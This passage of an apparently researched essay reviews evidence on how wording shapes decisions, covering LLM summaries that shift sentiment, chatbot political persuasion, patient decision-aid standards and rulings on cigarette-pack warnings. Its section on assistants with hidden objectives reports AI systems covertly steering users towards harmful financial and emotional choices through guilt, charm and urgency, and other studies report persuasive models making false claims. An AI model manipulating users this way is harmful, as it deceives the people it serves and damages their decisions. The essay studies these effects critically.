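| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The average is 26.4 per cent. An earlier version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* reported 21.9 per cent, and the whole increase comes from adding Gemma and Qwen. Those two were the newest of the six models, so the problem was not disappearing as models improved, though all six are old or small by the standards of late 2026.

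Alessa and colleagues call these changes framing bias, but they measured only sentiment. If a summary of the knee leaflet replaced "5 in 100 are worse off" with "a few are worse off", it would probably keep the same sentiment label and so count as unchanged.

Some of the changes may also be labelling errors. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customer's star rating for 92 per cent of a sample of 500 Amazon reviews. Suppose it mislabels 8 per cent of all texts, and its errors on a review and its summary are unrelated. The two labels would then differ in about 15 per cent of cases (1 − 0.92²) even if every summary were faithful. Three of the models have almost exactly this rate on reviews. The errors are probably related, since an ambiguous review tends to have an ambiguous summary, so fewer labels would differ by mistake. Labelling error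 could still explain much of the result for those three models, but not the much higher rates for Gemma and Qwen.

The paper also reports the direction of the changes for the four models in the earlier version. In reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, at 21 per cent for Phi-3-mini and 6 to 7 per cent for the others. In interview summaries, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions. Reversals between positive and negative were rare.

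One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to judge whether a summary is wrong. A customer praises a tablet's apps, speed and price, complains about its storage, and ends by saying that she is returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. The summary omits the speed and price but reports that she is returning the tablet, which is probably what another shopper most needs to know. One reviewer of the paper objected that such choices can be reasonable editorial judgement, and that nobody can tell whether the models do worse than human summarisers without comparing the two. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep the customer's sentiment, but accepted that they had not shown models to be worse than people.

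They also found that summaries clearly favoured the beginning of a text over the middle in about 10 per cent of cases. A summary of a review that opens with praise and turns critical later could therefore leave out some of the criticism.

Asking for neutrality made little difference. When Llama 3 8B was told not to alter the sentiment of the text or "incorporate framing bias", its rate of changed labels rose from 14.5 to 15.2 per cent for reviews and fell from 21.9 to 21.0 per cent for interviews. Of 18 remedies, the most effective on reviews was to make negative words less likely to appear. This lowered the model's rate only to 13.6 per cent, while the share of summaries that favoured the beginning of the text rose from 7 to 18 per cent.

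### A test of what readers would buy

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether altered summaries affect decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or models' summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for readers of the originals, and were willing to pay 4.5 per cent more.

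Readers of summaries were 62 per cent more likely to buy. The paper's abstract gives the figure as "32% more likely", but 32 is the gap in percentage points. The reported test (χ² = 78) implies roughly 650 decisions from the 70 people, and it treats each person's decisions as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. A gap this large would probably still be significant in a test that accounted for this.

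The 32-point gap in purchases is a poor estimate of the effect of a typical summary, because the researchers used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. In the four models with a published breakdown, about 4 per cent of review summaries did this. If each of these raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, the average effect would be about 1.3 points. That figure may still be too high, because all four models more often turned a positive review neutral, which presumably discourages buyers.

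The summaries also differed from the reviews in content. If a customer writes that a headlamp is bright but broke within a week, and the summary mentions only the brightness, a reader who wants the headlamp has a false belief about it. The experiment therefore shows that people act on the information in summaries, but not that they respond to wording when the facts stay the same.

### Summaries of hotels and cars

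On shopping sites, a summary usually combines many reviews. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 American hotels against 96,630 guest reviews, using a program that scores sentiment from −1 to 1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71 (d = 1.30). The gap was larger for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, which suggests that the summaries make bad hotels look more like good ones.

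One weakness of this comparison is that averaging the scores of many reviews is different from scoring one text that summarizes them. Suppose 85 per cent of a hotel's reviews score 0.95 and the rest score −0.65, for an average of 0.71. If most guests loved the hotel and some found it noisy, a fair summary would contain mostly pleasant words and could easily score 0.9. The scale also stops at 1, so a summary of glowing reviews can't score much above their average. Quan and Shen would need to check whether the summaries leave out common complaints before concluding that the summaries mislead.

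Real purchases provide better evidence of readers' preferences. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues report a nine-month experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales site, where the average car cost about $62,000. Some shoppers saw a summary of a car's strengths and weaknesses, some saw only the strengths, and some saw no summary. The site labelled some summaries as written by AI and others as written by a human editor, and left the rest unlabelled.

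| Summary | Asked for a dealer appointment | Bought the car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49% | 0.09% |
| Strengths and weaknesses, no label | 2.51% | 0.10% |
| Strengths only, no label | 2.70% | 0.12% |
| Strengths and weaknesses, AI label | 2.97% | 0.05% |
| Strengths only, AI label | 2.47% | 0.12% |

(Each rate counts a shopper once for every car she looked at.)

Without a label, leaving out the weaknesses led to slightly more appointments, and the difference in purchases could be due to chance. With the AI label, leaving them out led to fewer appointments but more than twice as many purchases. Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers think an AI has processed every review and so take both the strengths and the weaknesses more seriously, which makes them more likely to visit the dealer because of the strengths but less likely to buy because of the weaknesses. The experiment didn't test this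 explanation directly, and the purchase rates for the two AI-labelled summaries are based on only 38 and 87 sales.

Omitting a car's weaknesses leaves the shopper with fewer facts, so its effect is not purely one of presentation either. The label's effect is closer to that, because shoppers read the same kind of summary under either label. Among balanced summaries, there were 97 purchases when the label said a human wrote the summary and 38 when it said an AI did. Who appears to have written a description may therefore matter as much as how it reads.

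### Calmer news and accurate history

Web browsers can now summarise whatever article a reader has open. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 such summaries from Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet, covering 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets. On average, the source article supported 82.8 per cent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 per cent. The remaining 14.7 per cent contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted, often because of loose wording or added background.

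The summaries were also calmer than the articles:

| | Toned down, where the article had it | Added, where the article did not |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The two columns cover different articles, so we can't simply subtract one from the other. If fewer than about 36 per cent of articles express fear, more summaries add fear than remove it.

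Browsers mostly make emotional news more pallid, in the sense used in the vividness experiments. They also reduce political slant, though unevenly. Summaries were more neutral than the original for 41 per cent of articles favourable to Republicans, compared with 23 per cent of unfavourable ones. A qualitative analysis suggested that this difference might reflect how journalists express the two attitudes. Xia and colleagues audited texts, not readers, so the effect on political preferences is unknown. Since vivid wording alone has small and unpredictable effects on attitudes, removing the anger from one article may change little. Experiments on single messages cannot determine the effect on a reader who sees all her news this way for years.

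In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 people read summaries from either GPT-4o or Wikipedia (*AI biases can influence people's perception of history*, 2026). The summaries covered the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the American student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Karell said that a chatbot's answer can influence opinions even when it is accurate and nobody has asked it to persuade. He calls the effects "modest" in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* but thinks they could build up in people who use chatbots often.

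Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing two true descriptions of the same events. But two accurate accounts of a strike can include different facts. One might mention the workers' pay and the other the mayor's fear of revolution, so a reader's opinion could change because she learned different facts.

### What persuades people in conversation

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer objections. Two large projects published in late 2025 tested which kinds of chatbot message persuade people.

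*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants said how much they agreed with a position, discussed it with a model that argued for it, and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies. Some models had to supply facts and evidence, while others had to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or draw out the participant's experiences before arguing.

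Supplying facts worked best, moving people by about 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model had only a basic instruction to persuade. Appealing to moral values and drawing out experiences did worse than the basic instruction. Strategies that led models to make more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. This agrees with O'Keefe and Hoeken's finding, from research on ordinary messages, that adding evidence is one of the few reliable ways to persuade.

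Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. People were therefore responding to apparent evidence, some of which was false.

The link between facts and persuasion is slightly less certain than it looks, because the researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims. A model told to supply evidence may also sound more confident or write longer answers, and either might help to persuade. A cleaner test would vary the number of claims while keeping tone and length fixed.

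In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues studied voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland shifted by about 10 points. The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use any. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

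These voters were ranking two candidates, so the outcome is close to a preference in the strict sense. The effect most likely came from changed beliefs, because it shrank when the facts were removed. Neither project compared vivid and dry statements of the same fact. The results suggest that people who fear manipulation by chatbots should worry more about false or selective facts than about moving language.

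Models can also influence users through a political slant they haven't asked for. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, people talked freely with a liberal, conservative or unbiased model while forming opinions and making decisions. Those who used a partisan model were more likely to end up agreeing with its side.

### Assistants with hidden objectives

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied preferences more directly. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either money, such as which product to buy, or emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful financial options included products that were excessive or likely to create dependence, and the harmful ways of handling emotional problems were disengaging, venting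 and self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant.

A neutral assistant was instructed to act for the user's benefit. A manipulative one had a hidden objective to steer the user towards a harmful option. A third had the same kind of objective and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and urgency.

| Share of cases in which people switched to | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
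|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful option, money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| The best option, money | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| A harmful option, emotional problem | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| The best option, emotional problem | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These effects are large. Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful (76 to 87 per cent, depending on the group). In the financial decisions, 29 per cent of those who talked to the assistant with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with none who talked to the neutral one.

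The paper's abstract gives a figure of 35.8 per cent for the neutral assistant in financial decisions, but the results section gives 28.3. The manipulative assistants did much worse than the neutral one whichever figure is correct. But the discrepancy affects whether the neutral assistant helped people overall, because 31.7 per cent of its cases ended in a switch to the best option, which falls between the two figures. It may have led people to good and bad financial choices about equally often.

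Giving assistants a list of tactics as well as a hidden objective barely changed how often people switched to a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues conclude that an objective alone is enough to cause harm. That is consistent with the political experiments, in which psychological strategies added little. However, a model told to influence people covertly may use charm and urgency without a list, so the comparison can't show that such tactics are useless. The assistants given tactics also made things up in 3.9 per cent of their replies about money.

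The "neutral" assistant in this study tried to help the user, which can mean favouring the best option, whereas a neutral description favours none. The experiment shows that an assistant's objective matters a great deal, but it can't show how much an honest assistant would affect people by choosing one true description over another.

AI advice can also make people less sensitive to how a choice is presented. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 British and American adults on four biases, including anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number) and the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar one look better. Some people got no AI advice, some could click to see it, some saw it automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The advice reduced bias in some cases, depending on its design and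 on the bias. None of the four tasks tested vividness or different wordings of the same fact.

### Models are sensitive to wording too

A model meant to correct a patient's response to wording may also be influenced by that wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested models on versions of the disease problem and on similar choices about money, storm damage and a wildfire. Each choice was between a safe option and a gamble, worded in terms of either gains or losses.

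| Model | Safe option, gain wording | Safe option, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap after reading four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

(The gaps come from unrounded shares.)

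Most of these gaps are larger than the 22 to 26 points typical of people, but the comparison is not quite fair because the researchers asked the same model each question 30 times. A model that slightly favours the gamble can pick it almost every time, whereas 30 people with slight leanings would not all choose the same option. The percentages therefore measure how consistently a model responds to the wording more than how strongly.

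In the last column, the models could first read four of seven cards with details such as costs, timing and side effects. The gap shrank for five models but not for GPT-4o-mini. More information seems to help models, as it does people, but most of the cards counted against the gamble, so a model might have chosen the safe option under both wordings because the cards made it look better.

All six models answered without working through the problem first. Chandramouli and Gernand had switched off Gemini's "thinking" step, and the others were ordinary conversational models. Reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before answering, appear to be less sensitive to wording. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which gain and loss wording affected the conversational models but not the reasoning models. Someone who asks a reasoning model about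 the disease problem may therefore get the same answer however it is worded. The comparison covered choices between a safe option and a gamble, and its result may not extend to metaphors or stories, where arithmetic can't be used to show that two descriptions are equivalent.

Other experiments test wording that goes beyond gains and losses. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to vote for A or B in an imaginary worldwide ballot. In one wording, the model would survive if it chose A, and would die if it chose B and fewer than half of all people did the same. In the other, B voters would die if most people chose A, and everyone would survive if most chose B. The models picked B in 4.3 per cent of trials with the first wording and 68.8 per cent with the second. The shift was 100 percentage points for the Mistral models and 10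 for DeepSeek's.

Neither version can strictly be deduced from the other, although Wang and Zhang call them logically equivalent. Only the first states that A is always safe, and only the second states that everyone survives if B wins, so readers of each version have to infer what the other states. Part of the shift may therefore come from what each version leaves out, which is also a difficulty with the original disease problem.

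### Vivid wording and a model's choice

One experiment has tested vivid wording on models. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, collected more than 24,000 dilemmas from medicine, law, ethics and personal relationships, each with two options. They rewrote the dilemmas in three ways:

- retelling the scenario to bring out different values;
- describing one option's consequences in the short term and the other's in the long term;
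- making the option that the model had originally rejected more vivid.

They then counted how often three small models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, changed their choice. For comparison, they counted changes after an ordinary paraphrase.

| Rewriting | Choices changed | Choices changed by a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Time | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| Vividness | 9–17% | 11–19% |

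Ordinary paraphrases changed about 18 per cent of choices, which makes the reported average of 28.6 per cent less alarming. Much of the instability comes from small models giving inconsistent answers to any reworded question. Vivid wording changed choices no more often than a paraphrase did. When it did change them, the model's probabilities more often shifted by a large amount, particularly for Llama, so vividness may have had some effect that a count of changed choices doesn't capture.

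The experiment was meant to keep the facts the same, and a model that checked the rewritten texts rated them highly on this, but two of the published examples change the facts. In one, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which drops the claim that the ideology is harmful. In another, the vivid version of "censor the post" adds that this would stop it spreading. Someone deciding whether to censor the post would reasonably treat these as different facts. The high figure for values may therefore partly reflect changed facts, and the low figure for vividness is, if anything, too high.

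Hwang and colleagues also found that simple instructions to be objective made the models more sensitive to wording. The researchers reduced the problem only by adjusting the models' internal states, which an ordinary user can't do.

### From a user's wording to the answer

People often describe a decision to a chatbot in terms that already favour one side. A worried patient might write that 30 in 100 people get no relief from an operation, while a hopeful one might write that 70 in 100 get relief. If the model's advice follows the wording, it will reflect each patient's own attitude but look like an independent opinion.

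*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of this. The researchers sent seven models requests for advice on high-stakes decisions, with the same probability worded as a gain or as a loss. The recommendation changed between "yes", "uncertain" and "no" in 32.4 per cent of 6,644 matched sets. In 1,301 sets the advice went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and in 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". These two shifts make up about 92 per cent of the changes. Random inconsistency would have produced changes in both directions about equally often, so the wording must be responsible for most of them. People who rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them also noticed differences in how risky the option seemed.

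It is sometimes reasonable for an AI system to follow the user's wording. A patient who chooses to mention the failures may fear them, and a good doctor would take that into account. But a doctor could explain that her fear had influenced the advice. A patient who receives a plain "no" will probably think it is based on the probability, which is the same whether she mentions successes or failures.

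The experiment measured the advice, not its effect on readers. Nobody seems to have assigned people to describe a decision in different ways, recorded the model's answers, and then asked those people which option they prefer. The effect of the wording could grow or fade at each step. For example, a patient who wrote about failures already has them in mind, so an answer that dwells on failures might add little to her worry.

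### The comparison nobody has made

There also seems to be no published experiment in which a chatbot gives people the same facts in either vivid or plain language and researchers measure what those people then prefer. The studies of summaries changed the facts, the political experiments let the models choose their own claims, and Hwang and colleagues tested models instead of readers.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could fix a list of facts about the knee operation and the exercises, and have a model write a plain answer and a vivid one. People would check that each answer contained every fact on the list and no others. This check is essential because models asked for livelier wording may add details that make a treatment sound better or worse. The researchers would need to measure patients' beliefs and understanding as well as their preferences.

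They would also have to decide whether patients could reply. In an ordinary conversation, a patient who gets a plain answer can ask what a bad result feels like, and one who gets an upsetting answer can ask how often that result happens. If many patients asked, the two groups might end up with similar descriptions, and the chatbot's initial wording would matter less than the wording of a leaflet does.

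## Rules for neutral description in medicine, law and referendums

Long before chatbots existed, doctors, courts and election officials were trying to describe options without steering people. Some of their rules are precise enough for researchers to check leaflets against them.

### The standards for decision aids

The most detailed rules cover decision aids and come from the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration, which dates from 2003 according to Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*. Under the Collaboration's definition, a decision aid prepares people to decide with a practitioner and doesn't advise them "to choose one option over another".

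Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, describe how 202 people from 26 countries voted on the latest changes. The standards now have 7 criteria that define a decision aid, 10 "essential" criteria meant to reduce biased decisions, and 54 "enhancing" criteria that are desirable but optional. A policy brief, Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, lists them. These are the ones that bear most directly on presentation:

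| Rule | Status | How a knee leaflet could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Show good and bad features "in a balanced manner" | Essential | Describe the operation at length and the exercises in one line |
| Give probabilities in both positive and negative frames | Enhancing | Say that 70 in 100 have less pain and omit the other 30 |
| Use a common denominator | Enhancing | Report harm to 1 in 20 after surgery and to 3 in 100 after exercises |
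| Use the same time frame for every option | Enhancing | Compare pain a year after surgery with pain six weeks into the exercises |
| Describe the uncertainty around probabilities | Enhancing | Print "70 in 100" when studies range from 55 to 80 |

The rule about denominators exists because people often attend to the first number in a ratio and neglect the second. A patient who compares only the 1 in "1 in 20" with the 3 in "3 in 100" may think the exercises are riskier, although 1 in 20 is the same as 5 in 100.

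The one essential rule in the table is also the hardest to check. The previous version specified "equal detail" and gave similar fonts, sequence and statistics as examples, which a designer can verify by looking at the page. The new version requires a presentation that is neutral, unbiased, non-directive and complete, and designers may disagree about all four. The precise rules are optional, including the rule to give both frames, which has the best experimental support. Giving both frames removed the framing effect in some versions of the disease problem, but an aid can omit one frame and still meet the essential criteria if its assessor considers it balanced.

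An aid also no longer has to describe what it is like to live with the consequences of each option. It can instead ask patients which good and bad features matter most to them. It can therefore qualify without telling the knee patient what a bad result would be like on an ordinary day. David Lewis would presumably have objected, since he thought that valuing something properly requires imaginative acquaintance with it.

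Some authorities have made such criteria official requirements. The Washington State Health Care Authority certifies decision aids, and its criteria include "balanced detail" and a common denominator for any probabilities. A developer can avoid the denominator rule by leaving probabilities out.

### What balance means

For years the standards required balance without defining it. In 2013, Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues reviewed 40 articles in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* and found that only 12 defined balance. From these they defined it as the "complete and unbiased" presentation of options in a way that lets people process the information "without bias". This is nearly circular, so it gives little help to a designer who doesn't already know what bias is. They add that an unbiased presentation gives equal weight to positive and negative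 information and avoids value judgements.

Martin, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids*, revised the definition of balanced information. Their version requires a presentation that is, among other things, objective, complete and evidence-informed, and that "does not favor one option over another". These requirements can conflict. If the operation relieves pain more often than the exercises and causes little extra harm, a complete and objective account will lead most patients to prefer it. The definition makes sense only if "favour" means giving an option an advantage that the facts don't support. A designer then needs to know how much advantage the facts do support, which depends partly on what each patient values.

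Giving each option equal weight creates the same difficulty. An operation might have two benefits and six harms worth mentioning, while the exercises have two of each. Listing six harms for one and two for the other looks unbalanced, but leaving out four of the operation's harms would mislead people.

Advice from outside the decision-aid field deals with this more directly. Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *Five rules for evidence communication*, a *Nature* article whose authors include the statistician David Spiegelhalter, urge scientists to inform and not persuade. They warn against neat narratives and unwarranted certainty. Freiberger and Thomas (2023), in *Be clear, be trustworthy*, list the five rules:

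- inform, not persuade;
- offer balance, but not false balance;
- disclose uncertainties;
- state the quality of the evidence;
- inoculate people against misinformation.

The second rule allows six harms against two if those are the facts. The first concerns the writer's aim. Blastland and colleagues want communications that help people understand what is known and "do not lead people to a particular decision". This is more sensibly read as a rule against choosing words in order to produce a particular decision. Taken literally, it would forbid telling people that a bridge has collapsed, since nearly everyone who understood the warning would turn back. An outsider can't observe a writer's aim, so the rule works better as advice to writers than as a test of their text.

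Abhyankar and colleagues report an argument that decision aids may be slanted to counter a bias that patients already have. If most knee patients overestimate what surgery can do, an aid that emphasises surgery's limits might leave them with a more accurate overall view. Opponents reply that an aid can correct the misconception in a separate section and keep the main comparison even. The second approach seems safer, because the extra emphasis would mislead patients who don't have the misconception, and they couldn't know it was meant for others. Where the evidence clearly supports one option, Abhyankar and colleagues suggest calling the leaflet a "health promotion tool", so that nobody mistakes it for an impartial guide.

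### How assessors judge balance, and how often aids achieve it

Researchers usually check whether a decision aid is balanced by asking patients. In the ten studies that Abhyankar and colleagues found with at least ten respondents, people rated an aid's balance on a five-point scale. The share who called the aid completely balanced was between 71 and 96 per cent for the six aids that showed the options side by side, and between 16 and 57 per cent for the other four. The aids covered different decisions, so the layout may not explain the gap. Even if it does, a table can make a slanted selection of facts look fair. Abhyankar and colleagues note that the ratings don't objectively assess the balance of an aid's content.

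A patient whose only information comes from the aid can't notice what it omits. Her existing preference may also affect her rating, since someone who already wants surgery may see an accurate account of its risks as hostile. Version 5.0 partly addresses this bias with an optional criterion that undecided patients should have found the aid balanced.

In *Assessing the quality and communicative aspects of patient decision aids*, Vromans, Tenfelde and colleagues (2019) examined 21 aids for women with early breast cancer and judged 19 of them unbalanced. Nine gave more space to one treatment than to another, and 17 listed different numbers of disadvantages. Of the 16 with statistics, only 5 displayed them in a similar way for every option. Inconsistent display is the most serious of these failures, because one treatment can have more disadvantages than another, but that does not justify giving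 a percentage for one and a bar chart for the other.

*A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* (Berghold, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) rated five aids about high blood pressure much more favorably. Under the older standards, four received full marks for describing the options in equal detail. One of these, *High Blood Pressure: Should I Take Medicine?*, received the lowest possible mark for information on the probabilities of outcomes. An aid that gives no numbers for any option treats the options equally, but a patient can't weigh a benefit without knowing how likely it is.

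The difference between the two reviews probably comes partly from the assessors. Vromans and colleagues counted features and compared space, whereas Berghold and colleagues gave each aid an overall mark out of four. Assessors differ even when they use the same scale. For *Minimum standards for the certification of patient decision support interventions*, Durand, Witt and colleagues (2015) had four trained raters score 30 aids. After adjusting for which aids each had rated, the strictest rater's scores were about 7 points out of 100 lower than the most generous rater's. Only 3 of the 30 aids met all the proposed certification criteria. Most failed for reasons such as not saying when the aid would be updated (25 aids) or not citing evidence (14), so the failure rate is a poor measure of whether their descriptions were slanted.

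### Caution about patient stories

IPDAS has never required decision aids to include patients' stories. An early review for the collaboration, *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?*, found 13 studies that compared aids with and without a story, and in every study the two versions led to different judgements or decisions. When the versions contained similar information, people learned about equally from both. A knowledge test would therefore not have revealed the difference in judgements or decisions.

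Shaffer, Brodney and colleagues (2021) updated the review in *Do Personal Stories Make Patient Decision Aids More Effective?* They think stories may help in some situations, but they found too little evidence to recommend them as a necessary part of a decision aid. One danger is a biased selection of stories. *Risks and Benefits of Web-Based Patient Narratives* cites research by Khangura and colleagues in which the stories in decision aids more often showed patients who were satisfied with the outcome of their treatment.

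*Person-based co-design of a decision aid template* describes a compromise in an aid for people with a genetic predisposition to cancer. Patients liked stories and found them reassuring, so the template offers optional ones about how people made their decisions instead of what happened to them afterwards. This avoids the false impression that a few happy endings can give of the chances of success. The designers still worried that readers might follow whichever narrator they felt closest to, and that pictures of the narrators would strengthen this effect.

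One of the breast cancer decision aids that Vromans and colleagues examined is called *A Patchwork of Life: One Woman's Story*. In a randomised trial with 76 newly diagnosed patients, those who used it knew more and were clearer about their values than those who received only usual care. They were also more likely to prefer a mastectomy to breast-conserving surgery. Their greater knowledge suggests they had learned something relevant, but the trial can't show whether that learning or the story itself caused the shift in preference.

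The standards do include one test of the decision itself, an optional criterion that requires evidence that the aid improves the match between what matters most to an informed patient and the option she chooses. Durand and colleagues found no such evidence for 19 of their 30 aids, and Berghold and colleagues found none for any of their five. If a story makes a patient care more about avoiding a second operation, and she chooses the treatment that avoids one, her choice matches her values. But the test can't show whether the story gave her a better understanding of a second operation or only a greater fear of it.

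### "Purely factual and uncontroversial" information

American law limits when a government can force a business to describe its own product in the government's words. The First Amendment protects people from compelled speech as well as censorship, but the Supreme Court relaxed that protection for some commercial disclosures in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985).

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. His advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and Ohio disciplined him for the omission. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the state could require him to disclose the costs, because this was "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of his services. Required disclosures of this kind must be reasonably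 related to the government's interest and not unduly burdensome. Other required disclosures usually face a stricter test, under which the government must show that the requirement directly advances a substantial interest.

The advertisement also contained a drawing of the Dalkon Shield, which broke an Ohio ban on illustrations. The Court rejected the discipline for the drawing because it was accurate. The case did not raise the question of whether a picture that shocks people can be purely factual.

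The test suits a fact that a lawyer either mentions or leaves out, but presentation is seldom so simple. Craswell (2006), in *Taking Information Seriously*, criticises legal scholars for treating information as a set of particles, each true or false and either disclosed or withheld. He argues that a seller can disclose the same fact more or less effectively, for instance by varying its prominence. A statement can also inform people accurately about one matter while misleading them about another, and adding a correction can obscure something more important. On this view, calling a disclosure "factual" does not settle how large, prominent or striking it should be.

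### Pictures on cigarette packs

In 2009, Congress ordered that the top half of the front and back of every cigarette pack carry colour pictures of smoking's health effects. Tobacco companies sued after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose nine images in 2011. The images included a man exhaling smoke through a hole in his throat, a body with a stitched chest, and a weeping woman.

In August 2012 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled for the companies by two votes to one. It held that the images were not purely factual and uncontroversial, because the FDA had designed them to provoke emotion and push people into quitting. It said that some, such as the weeping woman, gave no information about health, and that others could mislead. For example, the man with the hole in his throat might suggest that smokers commonly need such an operation, whereas the FDA had meant him to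 illustrate addiction. The court applied a stricter test and found no good evidence that the images would reduce smoking. The FDA itself had predicted that they would lower the smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points, which it couldn't distinguish from zero.

Another appeals court, in Cincinnati, had upheld the 2009 requirement itself a few months earlier. It reasoned that some pictures, such as one of a diseased organ, could be factual, but it did not rule on the nine the FDA had chosen.

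The FDA started again with a 2020 rule containing 11 warnings, each pairing a realistic illustration with a sentence such as "Smoking causes head and neck cancer". The agency also changed its stated purpose from reducing smoking to improving public understanding of its harms. It chose the final warnings partly because people in its studies said they had learned something new from them.

In March 2024 an appeals court in New Orleans ruled that these warnings were factual and uncontroversial. It held that a picture can be factual even if it provokes a strong emotional reaction, and it read each picture together with its sentence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal that November. The case then returned to a Texas trial judge, who blocked the rule in January 2025 because Congress had specified nine warnings and he thought the FDA had probably exceeded its authority by issuing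 eleven. The FDA had planned to enforce the rule from February 2026, but the order left American packs with the small text warnings that Congress had prescribed in 1984.

The courts reached opposite results in 2012 and 2024, but they were judging different images with different stated purposes. The later court has the better argument on the general question, because a tumour is upsetting and an accurate picture of one will probably upset people too. The stronger objection in the 2012 ruling is about frequency. A picture of a woman with a tumour on her neck shows what the disease can look like, but neither the picture nor the sentence beside it shows how many smokers get it.

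The FDA's change of purpose also mattered. Its original goal was to reduce smoking, so the court asked for evidence that fewer people would smoke. Evidence about learning carried much more weight after the FDA changed its stated goal to helping people understand the risks. An agency therefore has a legal reason to measure what people learn from a warning and to say little about what they want afterwards.

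### What the pictures do to smokers

In 2016 Noel Brewer and colleagues reported a four-week trial with 2,149 smokers in North Carolina and California. Half had pictorial warnings on the front and back of their cigarette packs, and half had text warnings on the side.

| During or at the end of four weeks | Pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to quit | 40% | 34% |
| Had not smoked for at least the last week | 5.7% | 3.8% |

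The second difference, 1.9 percentage points, has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the true effect on quitting could be very small. The pictures also made smokers feel worse, think more about the harms and talk more about quitting. The pictorial warnings were larger and harder to miss than the text, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from the pictures themselves.

In a smaller trial, David Strong and colleagues gave 357 daily smokers near San Diego cigarettes in packs with graphic warnings, blank packs or standard American packs for three months. The graphic warnings increased thoughts about quitting but had no detectable effect on smoking. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as 1.9 points.

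Most American smokers say they want to quit, so a warning that prompts one of them to try may have helped her act on a preference she already had rather than changed it. To find out, researchers would need to ask smokers beforehand whether they want to quit, and then see whether the pictures affect those who don't.

### Testing a referendum question

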